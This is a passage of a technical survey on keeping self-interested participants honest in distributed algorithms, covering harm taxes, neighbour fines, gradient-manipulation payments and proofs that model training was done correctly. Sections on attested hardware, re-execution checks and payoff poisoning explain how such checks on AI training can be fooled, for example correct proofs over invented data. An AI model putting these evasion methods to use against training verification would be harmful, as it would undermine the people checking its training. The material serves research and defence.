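1. If participant 1 crashes before sending anything, the others have no sign that anybody wanted 1, so they must choose 0.
2. If it crashes only after they have decided, fairness gives 1 some chance of winning.
3. Somewhere between these extremes, there is an earliest crash that still gives 1 a chance. One of the last messages that participant 1 sends before this crash reaches, say, participant 2.
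4. If participant 2 pretends that the message never arrived, the others see what looks like a slightly earlier crash, and they choose 0. Participant 2 gets the value it prefers.

The others still reach agreement and have no evidence of a lie, so they never punish anyone.

A participant in this argument gains by knowing exactly who will crash and when. Halpern and Vilaça therefore assume that participants know only how likely each pattern of crashes is. They find a fair protocol that is in equilibrium with up to $f$ crashes, provided that $f+1<n$, that crashes are equally likely for everyone, and that crashes rarely stop information from getting through. Pretending to crash is now risky, because if $f$ others really do crash, somebody will count $f+1$ crashes and block agreement.

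Participants might not carry out the threat, since they would lose the agreement too. Halpern and Vilaça show that a slight extension of their protocol makes the threat credible, in the sense that each participant's best response to a detected deviation is to do what the protocol prescribes. The assumption about crashes is more doubtful, because a participant with inside knowledge, such as the operator of a shared power supply, could again tell when a lie was safe.

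### Taxing the harm to others

Participants in a distributed protocol may have to report their own preferences, relay other people's messages, and compute part of the result. A faithful implementation makes it most profitable for them to do all of these as specified. Designers usually do this by charging each participant for the cost it imposes on the others.

Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort (2013), in *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws*, first show how a more obvious payment fails. A leader has one unit of a resource to divide between two followers, and a follower who gets $z$ bears a cost of $(z-1)^2$. The leader doesn't know these costs, so it searches for the best division by adjusting a price:

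1. The leader announces a price $\lambda$.
2. Each follower answers with the amount that minimises its own cost plus $\lambda$ times the amount.
3. The leader raises the price if the answers add up to more than one unit, and lowers it if they add up to less.

When the price settles, each follower gets the amount it asked for and pays the price for it. If both comply, each receives 1/2 at a price of 1. If follower 1 instead asks for 1/3 every time, the price settles at 2/3, and follower 1 saves more on the payment than it loses by receiving a smaller share.

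The alternative is a tax on each follower equal to the harm its presence does to the others:

$$\text{tax}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(\text{chosen division}) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(\text{best division without } i),$$

where $v_j$ is follower $j$'s cost. Without follower 1, follower 2 would get the whole unit at no cost. Follower 1's tax is therefore whatever cost follower 2 ends up with. The table shows follower 1's position under both schemes (the tax rows are original arithmetic).

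| | Follows the rule | Always answers 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of its share | 1/4 | 4/9 |
| Payment at the settled price | 1/2 | 2/9 |
| Total with that payment | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Tax | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| Total with the tax | 1/2 | 5/9 |

With the tax, follower 1's own cost plus its payment equals the total cost to both followers, minus an amount that follower 1 can't influence. It therefore does best when that total is lowest, which the prescribed procedure achieves. A follower can still act on made-up costs, as in the misreport that Shah and Marden use, but it no longer gains by doing so because it has to pay for the resulting harm.

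Tanaka and colleagues prove that if a follower's cost could be any quadratic function, every incentive-compatible scheme that minimises total cost must charge this kind of tax, plus or minus an amount that doesn't depend on the follower's own behaviour. The ordinary price comes close to working only when each follower is too small to affect it.

To calculate the taxes, the leader repeats the price search once for each follower, leaving that follower out. A search that stops after finitely many steps gives only approximate taxes, so a small incentive to cheat remains. The leader can make this incentive arbitrarily small by running the search longer.

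The guarantee still covers only one deviator at a time. In another example from the paper, two followers must agree on a single number. Follower 1 wants 1, and follower 2 wants 2 but acts as if it wanted 3. If follower 1 complies, they settle on 2, and follower 1's total cost is 1. If follower 1 instead acts as if it wanted 0, they settle on 1.5, and its total cost falls to 0.5.

Collusion is a bigger danger. Each follower reports its own cost at the end of the procedure, and the leader uses that report only to tax the other follower. In the division example, if both followers reported a cost of 0 instead of 1/4, neither would pay any tax (original arithmetic).

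The scheme also needs a leader who can collect taxes. Tanaka and colleagues assume that followers can't tamper with each other's messages or drop out to escape a tax. The first assumption excludes the problem of followers altering messages they relay, but many networks can't avoid relaying.

### Fining lies that neighbours can prove

Hirvonen and Ranjbaran (2026), in *Designing Local Distributed Mechanisms*, study the case where participants carry the messages and run the algorithm themselves. In their main problem, neighbours in a network can't act at the same time, as with radio transmitters that interfere with each other. Each participant has a private value for acting, and the aim is to choose a set of participants, no two of which are neighbours, with a high total value.

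In the greedy algorithm, each participant announces a bid to its neighbours, and any participant that outbids all of its neighbours joins the set. Those who join and their neighbours then drop out, and the rest repeat the process. Each member of the set pays its critical price, the lowest bid that would still have got it in, so bidding its true value is optimal, as in a second-price auction. The set's total value is at least $1/\Delta$ of the maximum, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of neighbours any participant has.

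Hirvonen and Ranjbaran call a deviation detectable if the messages one participant receives prove that a particular other participant broke the rules. They assume that an outside body pays people enough to report such proof and fines the culprit enough to make the deviation unprofitable. They also assume that nobody can forge the proof, for example because participants sign their messages, and that all of a participant's neighbours see the same final action and payment. If a participant joins the set without having won, a neighbour who did win can detect it. If a participant announces too low a price, the neighbour who would have joined at that price can detect it.

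This leaves the lies that nobody can prove, including lies about ties. Suppose participant A has a neighbour B with a higher value, and B is tied with a third participant, C. If A could make C win the tie, B would drop out and A might get in.

To prevent this, each pair of neighbours draws random numbers jointly. Each participant picks one string of random bits for itself and another for its neighbour, and they exchange both simultaneously. To get its number, a participant takes its own string and flips each bit where the string its neighbour picked for it has a 1. If it picks 0110 and its neighbour supplies 1011, its number is 1101. Because the neighbour's string is random, the result is random whatever the participant picks. A participant that could wait to see its neighbour's message before sending its own could choose its result.

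With these tools, following the algorithm is an equilibrium even without supervision. But Hirvonen and Ranjbaran also show why this approach doesn't extend to many other algorithms. If the outcome depends on information that participants relay, a participant can give each neighbour a different account of the part of the network that the neighbour can't see.

Suppose, for instance, that the algorithm ranked participants by value divided by number of neighbours, to favour those who block fewer others. A participant worth 6 has three neighbours, each worth 4 and connected to nobody else. Its score is 2 and theirs are 4, so the neighbours should all join, for a total of 12. The participant instead tells each neighbour that it has no other neighbours. Its score becomes 6, and it joins at a price of 4 and gains 2, while the total value falls to 6. The three neighbours can't compare notes except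 through the liar. (The example is Hirvonen and Ranjbaran's, with original numbers.)

The tax on harm to others has the same weakness if participants must relay the information used to calculate it, since each could make the harm look small. The independent-set algorithm is safe because it relies only on comparisons between neighbours.

Payments still have to leave the system, so somebody outside must collect them. The assumption most likely to fail is that neighbours will report one another, because a neighbour who could report a deviator might accept a larger bribe to keep quiet.

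### Charging neighbours for manipulated gradients

Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, try to do without the outside collector. In their setting, $N$ participants train one model on data that each keeps private. Each holds a copy of the model's parameters, $\theta_i$, and updates it by

$$\theta_{i,t+1} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\theta_{j,t} - \lambda_t\, m_{i,t}.$$

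The sum is a weighted average of the participant's own parameters and its neighbours', $\lambda_t$ is the step size, and $m_{i,t}$ should be the participant's gradient, the direction in which its own error rises fastest. A selfish participant can multiply the gradient by some $a > 1$ to pull the model towards its own data. It can also add noise to make the model less useful to competitors.

Amplification gives the participant's data $a$ times the normal weight. Suppose five participants estimate an average, and participant 1's data centre on 10 while everyone else's centre on 0. From Chen and Wang's formula, participant 1 can change the result as follows by setting $a = 6$:

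| | Honest gradients | Participant 1 multiplies by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared estimate | 2 | 6 |
| Participant 1's squared error | 64 | 16 |
| Each other participant's squared error | 4 | 36 |
| Average squared error | 16 | 32 |

The remedy is a payment between each pair of neighbours after every round. Both compute

$$D_i = \lVert \theta_{i,t+1} - 2\theta_{i,t} + \theta_{i,t-1} \rVert^2$$

for themselves and for each other. This measures how much a participant's latest move differs from its previous one. The one with the larger value pays the other $C_t$ times the difference. For example, if one participant's parameter goes from 1.0 to 1.5 to 2.2, its moves are 0.5 and 0.7, and $D = 0.2^2 = 0.04$. If its neighbour's moves are 0.10 and 0.15, $D = 0.0025$. With $C_t = 100$, the first pays the second 3.75.

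Neighbours already exchange their parameters, so each can check the other's calculation. All payments go from one participant to another, so they add up to zero. Chen and Wang compare each move with the previous one because ordinary learning changes moves only slightly, which makes manipulation easy to notice.

The designer chooses a tolerance $\delta$, and sets $C_t$ so that in round $t$ no distortion larger than about $\delta/(t+1)^r$ is worth its price. The step size shrinks like $1/(t+1)^v$. A distortion that still pays can therefore move the model by at most about $\delta/(t+1)^{v+r}$. The exponents satisfy $v + r > 1$, so these movements add up to a finite amount however long training lasts. The total gain from lying, when everyone else is honest, is at most of order

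$$\frac{v+r}{v+r-1}\, L_R\, \delta,$$

where $L_R$ is the most that a participant's reward can change per unit change in the model. According to Chen and Wang, the bounds for earlier payment schemes, which also needed a central server, grow without limit as training continues.

The model still converges to the true optimum because the worthwhile distortions shrink to zero. If every participant's error function is strongly convex (curved upward by at least some fixed amount everywhere), the squared distance to the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/T^v$ after $T$ rounds. If the functions are only convex, the average excess error shrinks in proportion to $1/T^{1-v}$.

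In the experiments, five participants in a ring trained neural networks to recognise handwritten characters and to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Two of the five manipulated their gradients by amplifying them or adding noise. They gained from this when there were no payments, but honesty became their best choice once $C_t$ was high enough. When the manipulators chose their distortions to maximise their own net reward, training loss rose and test accuracy fell, and the payments reduced this damage. Chen and Wang show the sizes of these effects only in graphs.

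The experiments do little to test the theorems. The theorems assume convex error functions, which neural networks don't have, and the bound on gains assumes a single liar. The experiments also use a different payment formula from the theorem's. With the reported settings for the handwriting task, $C_t$ starts at 100 and reaches only about 210 after 10,000 rounds, whereas the theorem's $C_t$ eventually grows slightly faster than the number of rounds (original arithmetic).

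Honest participants may also have to pay. A participant whose gradients are noisier than its neighbours', perhaps because it has less data, will move more unevenly and owe them money. Its expected payment per round goes to zero, but only like $1/t^{v-r}$. The conditions on $v$ and $r$ keep this exponent below 1/3, so its total payments grow without limit (original arithmetic). Such a participant might well leave. Chen and Wang acknowledge that a tighter bound on lying requires higher payments, which could make participation uneconomic.

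Neighbours can agree on what one owes the other, but there is no central body to make the debtor pay.

The guarantee also covers only amplification and added noise. Chen and Wang leave out participants who give their neighbours' parameters less weight, arguing that these participants would lose the benefits of collaboration. But the attack Figura and colleagues studied works this way. Participant 1 would reduce its squared error to 0 by holding its estimate at 10. Its own parameters would never move, so its neighbours would make the payments.

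## The case for proving that the rule was executed

A participant that ignores its neighbours and holds its estimate at 10 escapes Chen and Wang's payments because the neighbours see its parameters but not how it computed them. Cryptographers and system builders regard this as a removable technical limit. If every message had to include evidence that its sender ran the prescribed rule, the others could reject any message without it. The evidence can be a mathematical proof, a certificate from a secure chip, or the result of someone else repeating the computation.

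### One bid, from commitment to check

A cryptographic proof starts with a commitment, which fixes a number without revealing it. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, use a standard type called a Pedersen commitment. To commit to a number $v$, a participant picks a random number $r$ and publishes

$$C = vG + rH,$$

where $G$ and $H$ are public elements of a mathematical group, such as points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add these elements or multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody can feasibly find the number that turns $H$ into $G$. The random $r$ hides $v$, and the participant cannot later claim that $C$ contains a different number.

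In the proportional auction, if both bids are 0.5 and the step size is 0.2, gradient bidding gives bidder 2 a next bid of $0.3 + 0.1v$, where $v$ is its value. With $v = 1$, the next bid is 0.4.

1. Before the auction, bidder 2 publishes $C$, its commitment to $v = 1$.
2. It runs the rule and bids 0.4.
3. The others work out that a bid of 0.4 requires $v = 1$. If $C$ contains 1, then $C - G = rH$, so bidder 2 has to show that it knows the number that turns $H$ into $C - G$.
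4. Bidder 2 picks another random number $k$ and publishes $K = kH$. The others reply with a random number $e$, and bidder 2 answers with $s = k + er$.
5. The others accept the bid if $sH = K + e(C - G)$.

If $C$ contained any other value, bidder 2 could pass only by guessing $e$ in advance or by solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. The answer $s$ doesn't reveal $r$, because $k$ is random. (This is Schnorr's standard proof of knowledge, with original numbers.)

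In this small example, the bid reveals $v$, so the commitment does not keep $v$ secret for long. It still stops bidder 2 from changing the value in a later round. In larger computations, a zero-knowledge proof lets the others verify that the output is correct without revealing anything else about the hidden inputs.

### Proving an update to a language model

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that complete updates to language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters were computed correctly. The updates use LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices. The trainer commits to the parameters, the data and the intermediate results, then proves that it correctly computed the model's predictions, the gradients and the resulting change in the added matrices. For matrix multiplication, the proof reduces the calculation to a check at a random point,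 which a wrong answer would almost certainly fail. For functions such as exponentials, it shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

The other participants need less than four seconds to check the result, but the trainer does far more work. For the slowest model, the trainer needs about 13 minutes on one high-end graphics processor to produce the commitments and proofs for a single training sample. At that speed, this report calculates that 10,000 samples would take about three months.

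The protocol also includes no proof of how the training sample was drawn, so a trainer could pick samples that suit it. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) propose to close this gap with a verifiable sampling procedure and a committed list of data sources. They report that proving takes only 17 to 31 seconds per step. However, much of their preprint covers unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, and its figures need independent confirmation.

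In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) test the finished model instead of proving the updates. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses some test text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts it. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long training lasted. But because the proof covers only the result, a trainer who used a different update rule would pass if their model predicted the text well enough.

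### Attested hardware

Secure chips can certify a computation without a mathematical proof of each operation.

1. The chip loads the prescribed program into an area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter.
2. It computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone changes the code.
3. It runs the program, then signs the hash and the output with a key that the manufacturer built in.
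4. The others check the signature and compare the hash with that of the agreed program.

Using trusted hardware to prove execution moves trust from the participant to the chip and its manufacturer. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) note that the guarantee depends on the chip's isolation, and cite attacks on AI workloads in trusted hardware. A participant that deviates out of self-interest is in a good position to attempt such an attack, since it usually has the chip in its own building.

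Some designers use attested hardware to settle disputes. In *EigenAI* (2026), when someone challenges an AI model's output, a committee repeats the computation inside secure chips. If the results differ by even one byte, the operator loses its deposit.

### Repeating the computation

Repetition can also work on ordinary machines. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, have at least two trainers do the same job. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong:

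1. Both trainers send hashes of the states they saved during training.
2. The referee finds the first hash on which they disagree. The trainers repeat the stretch before it, saving states more often, until they have isolated a single training step.
3. They compare hashes for every operation within that step.
4. The referee repeats only the first operation on which they disagree.

With 20 saved states at each level, the trainers repeat less than 6% of the run. The referee always accepts the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them submit the same wrong result, no dispute triggers a check.

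Honest trainers must also get exactly the same numbers, which ordinary software doesn't ensure. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and rounding then produces slightly different totals. Arun and colleagues fix the order of operations, which slows training.

Su and colleagues allow small differences instead, and use a single trainer who posts a deposit. The trainer commits to its saved states on a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can alter. A random draw then selects stretches of training for a committee to repeat. The committee compares gradients and accepts differences up to a limit measured beforehand on honest runs. If the trainer fails a check, it loses its payment and deposit. *TAO* (2025) relies on volunteers to raise challenges, and requires them to post deposits too so that false accusations are costly.

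How large must the deposit be? Suppose a trainer skips 10 of 100 stretches and the committee checks 5. The committee catches it with probability 42%, so the payment and deposit together must exceed about 2.4 times the cost it saves. A saboteur who alters only one stretch faces a 5% chance of detection. To deter it, the payment and deposit must exceed 19 times what successful sabotage is worth to it, which the designer may not know. (These are original calculations that assume perfect checks.)

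None of the attacks that Su and colleagues tested succeeded, including one designed to stay within the permitted differences. Their guarantee does not cover deviations that leave no visible trace in the gradients, or attacks on the optimiser's stored state. It assumes that most committee members are honest, that someone measured the limit on differences honestly, and that the committee may see the training data.

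In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which a trainer records intermediate states and a verifier repeats selected updates. Arun and colleagues recount that later researchers demonstrated practical attacks on such methods. Broadly, because verifiers permitted differences caused by honest rounding, they could also accept false records.

The reported costs of current methods vary widely, partly because the methods check different things.

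| Source | What the check covers | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | One update on one sample | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 s for proofs, plus 156–554 s for commitments |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's performance on chosen text | 1.1–13 billion parameters | 41–131 s for the operations covered |
| Arun and colleagues | A whole training run, if trainers disagree | Llama, 1 billion parameters | 67% more training time on one chip and 374% on a smaller one, plus a second trainer |
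| Su and colleagues | Random stretches of a training run | Qwen3 | 14.3% more computation |

### Proofs about rewards

Some blockchain protocols prove how a group divides its rewards without proving how its members learned. In Liang, Hua and colleagues' *SettleFL* (2026), participants train a shared model, and an aggregator combines their updates and scores their contributions. The protocol accepts these scores without checking them and makes the aggregator's reward record binding. One version requires a proof every round. A cheaper version lets anyone challenge the record before payment. For 800 participants and 50 rounds on a test network, fees at February 2026 prices were about \$5.54 for the first version and \$4.00 for the second.

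The paper argues that honesty is a Nash equilibrium in the cheaper version. The argument assumes that everyone is rational and knows everyone else's options and payoffs, and that the penalty for a cheating aggregator exceeds the fee for a challenge. It also leaves out collusion between the aggregator and participants. The comparison of penalty and fee doesn't include the effort of checking the record. A participant might skip the check if it expected the aggregator to be honest, since it would then expect no reward for catching it.

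*DAO-Agent* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) pays AI agents according to their Shapley values. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the group's result, over all orders in which the agents could join. A coordinator calculates these values and proves that it did so correctly. With ten agents, the calculation involves 1,024 possible groups. The proof takes about 12 minutes to produce and less than half a second to check.

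This proof shows that the coordinator used the committed figures for what each group achieved, but not that those figures were true. Suppose two agents would achieve 2 each alone and 6 together, so each should receive 3. If someone commits a false figure of 3 for what agent 1 would achieve alone, agent 1 receives 3.5 and agent 2 receives 2.5, and the proof still passes.

Xia and colleagues claim that no agent can gain by deviating from honest participation. Their argument covers only agents that change a committed output or tamper with the calculation. It leaves out agents that put in less effort before committing their output, although the paper lists this as a threat.

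### A correct computation on false inputs

All these methods leave the same gap. If $F$ is the prescribed rule and $y$ the claimed output, a cryptographic proof shows that

$$\text{the participant knows an } x \text{ such that } C \text{ is a commitment to } x \text{ and } y = F(x).$$

A proof that the rule was executed does not show that the input $x$ is the participant's true payoff or data, or that the participant acted on the output $y$. *ZKBoost* (2026), which concerns models built from decision trees, defines a valid proof of training as one showing that the prover knows a dataset that produces the model, but the dataset could be invented. Akgül and colleagues point out that attested hardware also cannot by itself settle disputes about which data a trainer used.

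In the auction, bidder 1 gains by holding its bid at 0.64. If it must prove every update, it can commit to a value of 4 instead of its true value of 2. Gradient bidding then leads it to the same bid of 0.64, and every proof passes. Similarly, in the example where four participants had data centred on 0 and a fifth held its estimate at 10, the fifth can follow the rule and claim that its data centre on 50. The group's average is then 10, as the deviator wanted (original arithmetic).

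Proofs of execution therefore restrict how a participant can deviate, but may not reduce how much it gains by doing so. They would expose the altered parameter and the substitute rule that Shah and Marden describe. But their impossibility theorem for self-interested participants would hold even with perfect proofs, because the deviator in it runs the prescribed rule exactly, on made-up payoffs.

Random draws are inputs too. In the mood-based welfare-maximising rule, a participant that chose its own draws could become discontent almost whenever it liked and still prove that it had applied the rule to those draws. The draws must come from a source the participant doesn't control, such as the joint drawing procedure of Hirvonen and Ranjbaran.

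A correct output also does not guarantee a correct action. A turbine's controller could prove that it had computed the right blade angle while a jammed motor held the blades at a different angle.

### When a proof is enough

A proof of execution is enough when the other participants can verify the inputs independently and observe the resulting action. This is often possible when a customer pays someone else to train a model, because the customer supplies the data and the rule, and the finished model is the only action that matters.

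An aggregator that combines other people's updates can also prove that it followed the agreed rule. In the protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues, each participant commits to its own update. The aggregator then proves that it excluded outliers by the agreed test and correctly averaged the rest. It therefore can't drop or reweight an honest update without detection, even though the public sees none of the updates. Participants can still send false updates, and the protocol relies on the outlier test to limit the damage. Under the attacks in their experiments, accuracy fell by less than 4% on average, and producing and checking the proofs took minutes.

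For a wind farm, the grid operator could install meters that sign each turbine's power readings, and sensors that report its blade angle. A proof that the controller applied the rule to the signed readings would then cover the whole update, provided the owner also could not control the random draws. The owner's private preferences would not matter, because the farm aims to maximise total power. No meter could measure a bidder's valuation, since only the bidder knows what the resource is worth to it.

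## Can the others tell a deviator from an honest participant with different payoffs?

Shah and Marden's impossibility proof relies on the fact that a participant running the update rule on false payoffs acts exactly like an honest participant who has those payoffs. Any rule that fines or excludes such deviators will therefore also penalize honest participants with unusual payoffs.

Trust scores and fines require identifying the deviator, but trimmed means and taxes on harm work without doing so. An older theorem shows that a deviator can also pass as an honest participant with different payoffs when participants exchange as many messages as they like.

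### The theorem from distributed optimisation

Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, prove that one deviator can lead everyone to any value it likes without being detected. This holds for any distributed-optimisation algorithm that always finds the shared decision with the lowest total cost when everyone complies. The costs are assumed to be convex with bounded slopes, but are otherwise arbitrary.

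The idea of the proof is short:

1. The deviator picks a target $\bar{x}$.
2. It invents a cost for itself whose slope at $\bar{x}$ cancels the combined slope of the others' costs. The total, including the invented cost, is then lowest at $\bar{x}$.
3. It runs the algorithm exactly as prescribed, using the invented cost.
4. The algorithm finds the lowest total for whatever costs its participants use, so everyone arrives at $\bar{x}$.

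Suppose four people live at kilometres 1, 2, 3 and 4 of a road and want to place a depot where their total distance from it is lowest. A fifth wants the depot at kilometre 10, and acts as if each kilometre between the depot and that point counted as five. Moving the depot one kilometre towards 10 adds at most 4 to the others' total and takes 5 off the fifth's claimed distance, so the group settles on 10 (original arithmetic). The deviator only needed to know how fast the others' total could rise as the depot moved, not where they live.

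This example also shows how much the theorem relies on costs being arbitrary. If everybody knew that each person's cost was their distance from the depot, the fifth person could lie only about where they lived. The depot would go to the median of the five reported addresses, and no false address could move it beyond kilometre 3.

*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) states that such deceptions escape detection because only the participant itself knows its function. Gadjov and Pavel cite this theorem to explain why resilient optimisation methods reach only a mixture of the participants' individual optima. According to the survey, under some attacks and step sizes the estimates stay within the range of those optima but never settle.

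The direct observations in Gadjov and Pavel's method expose a drone that lies about its position, but not one that reports its position truthfully while steering towards a place it has no real reason to prefer.

### Altering what one participant sees

Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, study a version in which the misreporter is an outsider. All the participants are honest and learn only from their own payoffs, but the outsider can change the payoffs that one of them observes. The researchers examine how much the outsider must change those payoffs, and for how long, to move the whole group.

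The attack replaces the payoff function $u_k$ of the chosen participant $k$ with

$$\tilde{u}_k(x_k, x_{-k}) = u_k(x_k + \delta,\; x_{-k}) + \Delta(x_{-k}),$$

where $x_k$ is its action, $x_{-k}$ the others' actions, and $\delta$ a fixed shift. The shift changes participant $k$'s best reply by $-\delta$, whatever the others do. The correction $\Delta$ raises or lowers the whole payoff curve so that the altered and true payoffs are equal at the new best reply. As the participant learns to play that reply, the outsider has less and less to alter.

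For example, two competing firms each choose a quantity $q_i$ and earn a profit of $q_i(1 - q_1 - q_2)$ (all numbers in this example are original calculations). Firm $i$'s best reply to its rival's quantity $q_j$ is $(1-q_j)/2$. In equilibrium, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9.

Now let $\delta = -1/8$ for firm 1. Its altered profit works out as

$$\tilde{u}_1 = q_1(1 - q_1 - q_2) + \tfrac{1}{4}q_1 + \tfrac{1}{8}q_2 - \tfrac{5}{32}.$$

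Only the term $\tfrac14 q_1$ affects what firm 1 does, because firm 1 doesn't control the other two added terms. It therefore behaves like an honest firm whose cost per unit is lower by 1/4. Its best reply rises by 1/8, and the new equilibrium quantities are 1/2 for firm 1 and 1/4 for firm 2. The table shows play moving from the old equilibrium to the new one, with firm 2 always giving its best reply.

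| Quantities | Firm 1's true profit | Profit firm 1 observes | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.080 | 0.111 |
| 0.400, 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.101 | 0.090 |
| 0.450, 0.275 | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.076 |
| 0.500, 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

The new resting point is the Stackelberg outcome with firm 1 as leader. Firm 1's true profit rises from 1/9 to 1/8, and firm 2's falls to 1/16. The falsified figures are firm 1's, so it could profit by falsifying them itself.

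Firm 2 cannot tell whether firm 1 has deviated from the update rule or its costs have fallen, because in both cases it sees firm 1 expand and keep its output high. If firm 1's costs had fallen, its expansion would be ordinary competition, and a rule that fined it for producing 1/2 would punish an honest firm for being efficient.

### How much alteration it takes

Yao and colleagues prove that this works in every strongly monotone game if the chosen participant's payoff is smooth enough and the shift is not too large. In a strongly monotone game, participants who follow their own payoff slopes are pulled towards a single equilibrium. The altered game is still strongly monotone, so the learning rules are still guaranteed to converge, but to a different point.

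Let $x^*$ be the original equilibrium and $\tilde{x}^*$ the new one. The first part of the theorem bounds the distance between them from below:

$$\lVert \tilde{x}^* - x^* \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\beta\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{\rho}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly play is pulled towards equilibrium, and $\rho$ measures how strongly payoff slopes respond to changes in actions. In the two-firm example $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 3$, so the theorem's lower bound on the distance is 0.04, and the actual distance is 0.19 (original arithmetic).

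The second part limits the total alteration. If the average squared distance to equilibrium after $t$ rounds shrinks like $t^{-2\alpha}$ without interference, then the total alteration over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^{\,1-2\alpha/3}$. This exponent is below 1, so the average alteration per round goes to zero.

The paper applies this to two algorithms for participants who see only their own payoffs. MAMD, from Bravo and colleagues (2018), has $\alpha = 1/6$. MD-SCB, from Ba and colleagues, has $\alpha = 1/4$, which is the fastest possible rate in this setting.

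The theorem's bound can be tightened. The alteration is at most proportional to the distance from the new equilibrium, and an average distance is never more than the square root of the average squared distance. The expected alteration in round $t$ is therefore at most of order $t^{-\alpha}$, and the total is at most of order $T^{1-\alpha}$. This step and the exponents in the table were calculated for this report from the paper's formulas.

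| | MAMD | MD-SCB |
|---|---|---|
| Total alteration, from the theorem | $T^{8/9}$ | $T^{5/6}$ |
| Average per round after a million rounds | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Total alteration, tightened | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |
| Average per round after a million rounds | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The averages ignore constants, so only the comparisons between them mean much. They do show that "vanishing" can be slow.

The outsider must know the chosen participant's whole payoff function but nobody else's. If it also knows how the participants' payoffs interact, it can choose roughly which way play moves. Yao and colleagues point out that a well-meaning planner could use the same method to improve an outcome by giving just one participant incentives.

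The attack is less effective in some games than in others. When firms compete on quantity, the shift can be any size, and the guaranteed distance falls as $1/n$ as the number of firms $n$ grows. In a version of the proportional auction, the shift must shrink as bidders are added, and the guaranteed distance falls as $n^{-5/2}$.

In the experiments, 10, 50 or 100 firms chose outputs between 0 and 50 using MD-SCB, and the attack shifted one firm's payoffs by 10 units. In every case, play settled away from the original equilibrium, and the total alteration grew more slowly than time. In a ten-firm run with a shift of −10, the firms' total profit also fell. Under that game's equations, the attack moves the equilibrium output from 16.4 for every firm to 34.5 for the altered firm and 14.5 for each of the others, and reduces total profit by about 10% (original arithmetic).

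The paper also reports that play moved less in larger markets. The equations don't support this for a shift of −10. The altered firm moves by 18 units when there are ten firms and by almost 20 when there are a hundred, while the effect on each of the others shrinks from 1.8 units to 0.2.

### Why fast learners are easier to move

The faster the participants learn, the sooner they reach the altered equilibrium and the outsider can stop altering anything. In the experiments, the fastest version of MD-SCB needed the smallest total alteration.

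A designer can use the same relationship for defence by making MD-SCB learn more slowly. Yao and colleagues prove that a version with speed $\alpha$ still converges to the true equilibrium if the total alteration grows more slowly than $T^{1-\alpha}$, regardless of its form or who receives it. Their own attack needs a total alteration of up to $T^{1-2\alpha/3}$, and they leave open what happens between the two rates. The tightened bound above closes this gap by reducing the alteration the attack needs to at most order $T^{1-\alpha}$.

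The defence greatly slows convergence. Against a total alteration of $T^{0.9}$, the best setting makes the squared distance to equilibrium shrink like $T^{-1/15}$. Over a million rounds, that is a reduction by a factor of 2.5, compared with 1,000 for undisturbed MD-SCB (this report's arithmetic, ignoring constants). The fastest version is only guaranteed to withstand a total alteration of about $T^{1/4}$.

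The trade-off doesn't hold for every algorithm, at least in theory. For MAMD, one setting gives both the fastest proven convergence and the highest proven tolerance, a total of about $T^{2/3}$. In experiments, however, faster versions of MAMD needed less alteration.

Slower learning also works only against an outsider with a limited budget, and the designer has to estimate in advance how much that outsider can alter. A participant can falsify its own payoffs without using up any budget, so it can keep adding 1/4 per unit indefinitely.

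### Copying a rival's experiments

A deviator can also distort what another participant learns without changing that participant's payoffs. *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can be done to participants who find their best action by constantly making small experiments.

Suppose a firm sees its own profit but doesn't know how profit depends on price. It adds a small, regular wobble to its price, $x_1 = u_1 + a\sin(\omega_1 t)$, where $u_1$ is its underlying price. It raises $u_1$ if profit tends to be higher when the wobble raises the price, and cuts $u_1$ if profit tends to be lower. The rival does the same at a different frequency, $\omega_2$. Because the frequencies differ, each firm can separate the effects of the two wobbles over time and recover the slope of its own profit.

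The deceiver, firm 2, adds a copy of firm 1's wobble to its own price:

$$x_2 = u_2 + a\big(\sin(\omega_2 t) + \delta \sin(\omega_1 t)\big).$$

Now both prices go up whenever firm 1's wobble is up. Firm 1 attributes the whole change in profit to its own price, so instead of the true slope of its profit $\pi_1$ it recovers, on average,

$$\frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial x_1} + \delta\,\frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial x_2}.$$

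A higher price at firm 2 sends customers to firm 1, so the second term is positive and firm 1 concludes that it should charge more. Firm 2's own learning is unaffected because no other firm copies its small price changes.

In Tang and colleagues' example, buyers always purchase 100 units in total and somewhat prefer firm 1. Both firms have costs of 30 per unit. Firm 2 aims for a profit of 1,000 and adjusts $\delta$ until it reaches that target, at $\delta$ of about 0.79. The table compares the results with those of a milder deception. The figures were calculated for this report from the paper's formulas.

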